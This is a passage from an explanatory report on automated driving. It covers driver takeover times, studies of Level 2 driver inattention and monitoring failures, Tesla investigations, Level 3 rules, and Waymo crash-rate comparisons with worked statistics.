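Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, analyzed 51 studies at the National Technical University of Athens. Some of their results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues:

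| Factor | Zhang and colleagues | Sekadakis and Yannis |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Faster takeovers | Urgent requests 36.7% slower |
| More traffic | Slower takeovers | 10.8% faster for each step up in traffic |
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower, for large budgets against small ones | 1.8% slower for each extra second |
| Having a takeover request at all | 0.58 s faster | 64.7% faster |

The two reviews agree on the direction of the last two effects but differ widely on their size. Ten extra seconds of budget would add about 20% according to the Athens figure, or half a second to the average takeover of 2.72 seconds. The 0.58 seconds saved by having a request is about a fifth of that average, well short of two-thirds.

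For the effect of traffic, comparisons within one experiment deserve more weight than patterns across experiments. Liang and colleagues tabulate results from Körber and colleagues, in which younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. This supports Zhang and colleagues, though heavy traffic may keep people more alert in other settings. The disagreement about urgency could come partly from wording, since "urgency" can mean either an alert that sounds urgent or a short time budget. In Gold's experiment, drivers acted sooner when they had less time.

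### Why nobody should design for the average

A car traveling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h or 67 mph) covers 30 metres for every second of takeover time if it holds that speed until the driver acts. A driver who then brakes fairly hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a full stop |
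|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 82 m | 157 m |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 375 m |
| 19.79 seconds | 594 m | 669 m |

To give 10 seconds' warning of an obstacle at this speed, the car must recognize it from 300 metres away. Whether it can depends on the range of its sensors and on whether anything blocks their view, as the swerving vehicle did in Gold's experiment. The car can shorten these distances by braking while it waits for the driver, but it still has to see the problem early.

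Takeover times are also right-skewed. Most drivers take about the same time, but a few take much longer and almost none take much less. If eight of ten drivers take 2 seconds, one takes 4 and one takes 8, their average is 2.8 seconds, which is close to the real average. If the car allows 2.8 seconds, two of the ten will not have acted when it reaches its limit. If the maker doubles the time to 5.6 seconds, the slowest driver is still late.

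Zhang and colleagues' numbers probably understate how long some drivers need to take over. Each of their 520 figures is the average of a group, which hides the slowest individuals, and studies tended to leave drivers who never reacted out of their averages. Times also varied more within groups that had longer averages (the correlation was 0.82), so a distraction that slows the average driver may delay the slowest ones by much more.

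The slowest drivers matter because a popular car model would issue many takeover requests. If 100,000 cars each hand over once a day and 99.9% of drivers respond in time, 100 drivers a day are late. Many would be unharmed, because the car might brake or the obstacle might move, but the manufacturer has to plan for them. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from takeovers beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget based on averages. An experiment with 30 participants is too small to measure how long the slowest driver in 100,000 would take.

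### After the first touch

Drivers who take over in time may still drive badly. Gold and colleagues measured how hard each car braked and swerved by its highest acceleration after the takeover request. This peak averaged 6.81 metres per second squared among drivers given 5 seconds to take over, compared with 2.89 among people who had been driving by hand and had the same 5 seconds. With 7 seconds, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78. Three people in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulders before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

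The groups were small, with 13 and 15 automated drivers and only 8 and 5 manual ones, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the result makes sense, because someone who has been looking at a screen has to find out while steering which lanes are free, which a manual driver already knows. Liang and colleagues list the average first input in Gold's experiment as 2.10 seconds for the 5-second group and 2.89 for the 7-second group. The 7-second group therefore used about 0.8 of its two extra seconds before acting and had about 1.2 more for the maneuver.

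A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter times were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. People react fastest in the most dangerous situations, so this doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, describes an earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal at once but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along.

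In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how long drivers take to regain steady control after a takeover. They analyzed 37 experienced drivers in the University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway with gentle curves at 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. After each switch-off, the person drove for a minute before the automation came back.

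For about the first 10 seconds after taking over, drivers made very few steering corrections. They then made many in quick succession, and the car wandered more in its lane. On both drives, steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre. Drivers controlled the car better when the automation switched off at regular intervals. When it switched off because they had looked away, their gaze kept shifting for up to 40 seconds.

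The experiment suggests that for more than half a minute after a takeover, a driver is less ready than usual for a second problem, and Merat and colleagues call for research on how drivers would cope with a sudden event in that time. It doesn't show that drivers need 40 seconds to take over safely, although people sometimes quote the figure that way. The automation switched off without the advance warning that a Level 3 car should give. Unsteady steering on an easy road is also not the same as losing control, and most of these drivers would presumably have managed an ordinary bend after 15 seconds.

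### Handovers without a deadline

Most takeovers need not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on freeways can use its map to alert the driver minutes before the exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested this kind of handover in a simulator with 26 people at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and an icon prompted the driver to take control or give it back. The researchers set no obstacle or deadline and told participants to take over only when they felt safe. While the car drove itself, participants watched the road on one drive and read *National Geographic* on another.

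Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), gives the full results. The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds (range 1.98 to 25.75) without the magazine and 6.06 seconds (range 3.18 to 20.99) when drivers were reading it. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues put the difference between unhurried and hurried handovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds at the median.

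Many participants probably waited because they could, so these times don't measure how long people need. But they show what happens if a designer uses a time budget from emergency experiments for every handover. In a University of Southampton statement, *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned that a lead time of 7 seconds in routine traffic could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Those are acceptable ways to avoid a crash, but they endanger other traffic at an ordinary exit.

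Seven seconds became a common choice partly because of Gold's experiment, although Gold and colleagues reported that distracted drivers still performed worse than manual ones with that much time. Other reviewers have preferred 10 seconds. The recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected run from 5 to 15 seconds, and they divide each one into the takeover time and a buffer:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

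In those studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00, so more than two-thirds of the recommended budget came after the driver's first input. In an earlier version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had expected the buffer to be only "a small positive number". The 6 seconds is an average of recommendations from researchers who used different tests and standards, so it is not a proven safety margin. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 to keep collisions below the chosen limit.

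Liang and colleagues think that results get worse again if drivers are given much too long to take over, because they may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. They describe this pattern only in general terms, and the studies they cite differ on where it begins. One team tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, while older participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

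They propose a time budget that adapts to the driver. The car would use cameras and sensors in the cabin to predict how long the driver currently needs to take over, then add a buffer. This is sensible for planned handovers, since a car that detects its driver reading can request the takeover earlier. It helps much less with surprises. If the car first detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead while travelling at 30 metres per second, there are only 5 seconds before it reaches the obstacle, however slow the driver is. The car could slow down in advance whenever the driver seems unready, but few people would buy a car that does so when they start reading.

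### Eyes on the obstacle

All these experiments rely on the driver knowing when to act, but in a Level 2 car the driver may have to act with no takeover request. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this with real cars on a test track. Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a system that worked very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

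Some of the drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders when they stopped paying attention. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers in those crashes saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, so they did not understand that they had to act. That expectation is understandable after half an hour without a failure. Unlike the people in Bainbridge's argument, these drivers had not stopped watching. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a follow-up using 54 of the same participants, identified three patterns of behavior before the conflict that were associated with crashing, so a car might be able to spot some of these drivers in advance.

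Victor and colleagues recommend that makers either design automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead. The first option supports Level 4. But the experiment is weaker evidence against Level 3, because with a clear request to take over, these drivers would have known they had to act. However, a car can't make that request for an obstacle it has failed to recognize.

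### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Researchers can safely repeat the same emergency in a simulator, and simulators are probably reliable about which conditions slow people down. They are less reliable about how many seconds people need, which they can underestimate or overestimate. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants know they are in an experiment. Participants therefore have reason to expect that something will happen, and in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, people who could anticipate the request to take over were about half a second faster. But nobody in a simulator can get hurt, so participants may hurry less than they would on a real freeway.

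The sessions are also short. Gold's drivers waited about 14 minutes for a takeover request and Eriksson's waited less than a minute, whereas the owner of a good Level 3 car might go weeks without an unexpected request. When it came, some owners would be tired, drunk or asleep. In the few studies that tested it, having their eyes closed before the request added 1.19 seconds to drivers' takeover times, but resting one's eyes for a few minutes in a laboratory is very different from falling asleep on the way home. Owners' takeover times are therefore likely to have a longer tail of slow responses than the experimental ones, even if the experimental average is about right.

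The experiments are good evidence against relying on a distracted driver in an emergency at freeway speed, but much weaker evidence against planned handovers. If the car alerts the driver two minutes before its exit, a driver who needs 25 seconds to take over has enough time. If the driver never responds, the car still needs to stop somewhere safe, and a car that can always do this by itself is effectively a Level 4 car for freeways. It would still have a steering wheel for the last few miles home, but it would not rely on the driver to prevent a crash on the freeway.

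The findings about time budgets, handheld devices and alerts apply only to cars that return control to a driver. They cannot show that an ADS is good enough to drive without a person, because the experimenters decided in advance when the simulated automation would return control. For a Zoox or a Cybercab, the corresponding measurements would be how often the ADS meets something it can't handle, whether it detects the problem in time, and how safely it stops.

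## What drivers do in partly automated cars on public roads

Researchers study what drivers do outside experiments by installing cameras in cars and letting people drive as usual. Most of these studies cover Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road at all times.

The results are relevant to whether carmakers can gradually improve a car that its owner supervises until it can drive itself anywhere. They provide little evidence about how well a robotaxi drives with no one in the driver's seat, but they help explain why some companies chose to build robotaxis.

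### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran several trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the Volvo trials, in which 29 people from the Boston area drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed 139 hours of freeway video and marked, second by second, when drivers were handling a phone, using the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming or reaching for something.

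Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of its driving time each group spent on these activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B, between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
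| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

For the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when they drove by hand. Their distraction while using it more than tripled over the next two weeks. From the start, drivers in group C were busy with something else about a third of the time.

This fits Bainbridge's argument that people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, but some of the percentages come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities. One driver eating a single meal could account for much of that. In group A, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving late in the study could be due to chance. Group C's figures are more reliable because it drove with the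 system for 26 hours, but nine people are still a small sample.

Group A also isn't new evidence, because IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) had already reported on an earlier version of its data. After correcting errors in the video coding, IIHS estimated that those ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Taking both hands off was still fairly rare. In the later analysis, group A's hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

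### Drivers who step in

MIT's recordings of Tesla owners are more reassuring. In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues published an analysis of nearly 19,000 occasions when owners disengaged Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. Many of these involved some difficulty on the road, which the owners generally dealt with in time. The researchers concluded that the owners had stayed alert enough to supervise the system.

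The newest road data come from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers and studied 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. This is weak evidence of vigilance, because their median lead was only 0.08 seconds and braking is a common way to switch such a system off.

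Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver normally would, which is a better sign that they were paying attention. Wang and Zhou worked out what was normal from how drivers braked after taking over. Drivers apparently noticed when the car was slow to brake and acted without waiting for a takeover request.

The danger did not end as soon as drivers acted. Engineers measure such danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases Wang and Zhou studied in which the car was still closing in when the system switched off, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2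 seconds after the system switched off, so a driver who starts braking at the last moment may be too late.

The studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Volvo team counted how often drivers did things unrelated to driving, and the other two teams examined times when drivers took over. A driver can look at a phone several times an hour and still catch nearly every problem, as long as few problems arise during those glances.

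Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to do so one time in a hundred. Researchers who follow that driver for 10,000 miles will see about ten takeovers and probably no failures. But a million such drivers, each covering 10,000 miles a year, would fail 100,000 times a year. Perhaps few of those failures would cause a crash, but a study of a few dozen people could easily miss a problem that matters across a whole fleet.

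The drivers and systems also differ. Many of Wang and Zhou's clips come from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driving system, and who probably know more than most owners about how such systems fail. Researchers introduced Volvo groups A and B to Pilot Assist mainly by explaining its limits but told group C more about its benefits, which may be one reason group C was more distracted. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others stop centering the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, based on a survey of 1,260 owners, suggests that this difference affects attention. Drivers also have more reason to watch a system that makes frequent mistakes, so the reassuring results for older Autopilot software may not hold for a better system.

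### Google's commuters

Google encountered the same problem before most of this research existed. In its monthly self-driving report for October 2015, the company described a trial that began in 2012, in which employees used its self-driving Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They had promised in writing to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them, but one turned around while the car was travelling at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

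John Krafcik, who by then ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the footage also showed people napping and putting on makeup. The company gave up on features that required a driver to take over in an emergency, and in 2014 it unveiled a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. California's rules required controls for testing on public roads, so Google fitted removable ones.

Google's evidence is weaker than the Volvo trial because Google published anecdotes rather than rates and had a commercial interest in presenting its own approach as the only safe one. But the drivers were employees who had made a promise and knew they were on camera, so their lapses are hard to attribute to ignorance. The lapses were a good reason not to rely on commuters as a backup, but they were not evidence that the software could drive alone. Waymo's passengers still ride in cars with steering wheels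 twelve years after the prototype.

### Professional test drivers

If ordinary people supervise these cars poorly, a company can hire professionals. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), cited by Liang and colleagues, studied 1,143 takeovers in real self-driving cars from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72-second average in the pooled experiments.

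These times are best read as how quickly people can respond when they are already watching, and they do not carry over to ordinary owners. A test driver is trained and paid to watch an unfinished system and expects it to fail. The owner of a Level 3 car may be reading when the request to take over comes, and has to put the book down first. The companies also measured the times themselves and may not all have started timing at the same point.

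Professional safety drivers can also stop watching the road. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone and glanced up about a second before the collision.

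The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Uber had cut the crew from two people per car to one and had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. The crash supports the theory that long, uneventful driving makes people inattentive, but the missing safeguards matter equally, because a second crew member or working automatic brakes might have prevented the death.

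### What a driver-monitoring camera misses

Makers of partly automated cars usually respond to these findings by monitoring the driver. Older systems sense small forces on the steering wheel and infer that the driver's hands are on it. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message or sounds a chime, and some cars eventually slow down and stop.

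The older method relies on a wheel sensor, which can detect a driver's hand but not whether the driver is distracted. It failed in Mountain View, California, five days after the Tempe crash, when a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier at a freeway exit, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Huang had been playing a game on a phone, which NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites as a clear example of intentional misuse.

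A camera can monitor drivers better, but the two crashes in NTSB's 2026 report show how it can fail. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at more than 70 mph on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, when a vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a stationary car. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in either crash.

In the first, in San Antonio in February 2024, the camera recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds:

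| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

BlueCruise first alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, and even a brief glance back restarted the count. In the last five seconds before a crash that killed the driver of a stationary car, the car using BlueCruise travelled about 167 metres. Its driver looked at the screen for four of those seconds, but the system still classified the driver as attentive.

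The second crash happened a week later, at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone in Philadelphia. The Ford's camera recorded its driver looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. But an image showed the driver holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested a volunteer in the same position in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better monitoring alone might not have saved the two people who died.

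Ford could fix some of this with stricter rules. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, gives top ratings only to cars that respond when the driver looks away for three seconds. They must also respond when short glances away total 10 seconds in any 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. According to the NTSB, the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system with those rules would probably have responded. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring.

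### Whether alerts restore attention

An earlier warning helps only if the driver then keeps watching the road. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash but was looking at the screen again by the last five seconds.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the same habit in a trial with MIT. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of these, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

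The drivers soon learned to stop the alarms, usually by nudging the wheel, and then carried on with what they were doing. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but the rate at which they escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%. Escalations alone would be a misleading measure of the system's success, because cameras showed drivers looking away, taking their hands off the wheel and doing other things more often around each alert.

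As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same person. A lockout is more useful than another chime because it protects people from a driver who ignores warnings. The lockouts also show that a few drivers can account for much of the danger, so an average across all drivers may miss the riskiest ones.

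The trial tested only a wheel sensor, and a good camera should be harder to fool. But even perfect eye tracking would not solve the problem Victor and colleagues found on their test track, where 28% of drivers crashed into an object they were looking at, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road. A camera measures where drivers look, not whether they understand that they have to act. Monitoring is worth having in a Level 2 car because it can catch many of the worst lapses, but there is little evidence that it can make an ordinary owner a dependable backup.

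Level 2 does not seem to have made driving safer, either. In an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models cited by NTSB, cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. Any benefit from automated steering may be small, or driver inattention may cancel it out.

### The federal investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as freeways. It therefore requires more varied supervision from drivers than BlueCruise does, and its failures are more relevant to whether a car could drive itself anywhere.

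According to Electrek, three federal inquiries into the system were under way in March 2026. That month, NHTSA upgraded the one on poor visibility to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. That inquiry involves 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek adds that the inquiry began in October 2024 with four crashes, and that NHTSA was examining six more incidents that might be related.

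Another inquiry concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. In a December 2025 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) cited 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It asked the company to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. This matters for a supervised system because even an attentive driver may have too little time to intervene if the car suddenly turns into oncoming traffic.

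In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) told Tesla that it had found numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. More deaths have since appeared in the federal records. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described filings that listed one of Tesla's systems as in use, though redactions hide much of what happened.

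A crash can count as having the system "in use" even if the system did not cause it, because the reporting rule applies if a driver had the system on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened an investigation, adding to nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). A month later, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests the software was not to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

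Comparing Tesla's total with other makers' is just as misleading, because a maker that hears about fewer crashes reports fewer. NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all Level 2 reports. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. The investigations show that Tesla's system makes serious mistakes and that drivers don't catch them all, but they don't show how often either happens per mile.

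### Level 3 on sale

A Level 3 car should be a fairer test of the human fallback, since its driver is allowed to look away and the car has to alert the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, sets the rules for cars that drive themselves within a freeway lane. It took effect in 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h (37 mph), which an amendment later raised to 130 km/h.

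Under the regulation, a car that needs the driver to take over issues a transition demand, or takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop by itself, but it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before beginning to stop. In 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The car must also brake for an imminent collision without waiting for the driver, and regularly check that the driver is in the seat and awake.

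Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's handovers without time pressure took more than 20. The regulation allows for slow responses by requiring the car to stop if nobody takes over, so it relies on the driver less than the term "human fallback" suggests.

Few people have used these cars. Honda leased 100 of its Legend sedans in Japan from 2021, with a Level 3 system that worked only in expressway traffic jams, at up to 50 km/h. Even if each had covered 5,000 miles a year in that mode, which is generous for a system confined to jams, the fleet would have needed more than three years to reach the 1.6 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a basic comparison of crash rates. Their figure assumes no crashes during those miles.

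Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, which it introduced in Germany in 2022 at up to 60 km/h. It later raised the limit there to 95 km/h and offered a 40 mph version in California and Nevada, but it left the option out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026. BMW put a similar system in its 7 Series in 2024. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, developed one and shelved it, according to a Reuters report of August 2025. A buyer who pays thousands of dollars for a system that works mainly in slow freeway traffic gets little use out of it, so poor uptake is stronger evidence about price and limits than about whether drivers can take over safely.

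Other makers still plan to let drivers take their eyes off the road. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would introduce such a system in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Ford announced the same target year in January 2026. If both keep to that date, the first large trial of relying on ordinary owners to take over when the system asks will begin about two years before the end of 2030, in cars that still have steering wheels. The most useful result would be the share of takeover requests that owners miss after months of uneventful driving, which neither a simulator nor a four-week trial can measure.

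## Crash rates of cars with no driver

When nobody is in the driver's seat, a car's crashes mostly reflect how well its automated driving system drives. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, and they crash far less often than human drivers in the same cities. These results are strong evidence about driverless service in a limited area, but they provide little information about freeways or snow, and nearly all of them come from one company.

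### Making the two sides comparable

Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each. Most of the work goes into making these figures comparable, because companies and people report crashes so differently.

Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes to NHTSA. Until the agency raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, this included minor scrapes that most drivers wouldn't report. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police.

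Analysts can allow for this difference in reporting by counting only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag inflates. They can also scale up the crash count for human drivers. If the police hear about 68% of injury crashes, for example, analysts can divide the police count of those crashes by 0.68. A third option is to exclude trivial crashes from the companies' reports.

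Analysts comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash, but the total mileage includes both cars' miles. According to Waymo's safety page, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

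Crash rates also depend on where cars drive. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.4. A taxi fleet that is just as safe in each area but drives 80% of its miles downtown would average 5.2 and look more than twice as dangerous. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. This is right in principle, but it raises the human benchmark considerably, so it matters whether other methods give a similar answer.

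### One comparison from raw counts to a percentage

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made such a comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, had a person driving or were not really crashes, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

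They then read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, in 49.957 million miles of driving. In the same years and urban areas, also excluding freeways, human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 221,992 million miles.

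Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% fewer

A count as small as 64 could easily have been 55 or 75 by luck. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval multiplies and divides the ratio by a factor that depends on both counts:

e^(1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/901,525)) = 1.28

Dividing and multiplying 0.32 by 1.28 gives 0.25 and 0.41, close to the interval of 0.25 to 0.40 that Teoh and colleagues report. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 60% to 75% lower than that of human drivers. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of only 64 crashes, so adding more human drivers would barely change it.

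Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. The San Francisco result probably understates the reduction, because the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result.

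The judgments about what a reasonable person would report are subjective, but they seem to err against Waymo. Even among the incidents the researchers were confident about, only 68% have police involvement noted in the federal records.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo updates its own comparison with human drivers every three months. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which something touched a moving or stopped Waymo in traffic, regardless of fault. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

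| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reductions vary by type of crash, and the pattern is informative:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
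|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit a driverless Waymo from behind and only 2 in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. Per mile, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference.

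Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result without using mileage. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes among human drivers, one vehicle strikes for every one that is struck. In the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars, across all operators, the driverless car struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time it was struck, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Jang notes that a car that brakes abruptly gets hit more often, which would make the driving look better than it is. Whether or not the cars brake abruptly, better software can prevent only some of the crashes that happen because other drivers follow too closely.

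Jang also gives a reason to be careful with the companies' own descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model working from the written accounts classified only 7 of them that way, apparently because the operator's framing influenced its output. Teoh and colleagues relied on people to read such accounts, and people may be harder to mislead, but the accounts were no more neutral.

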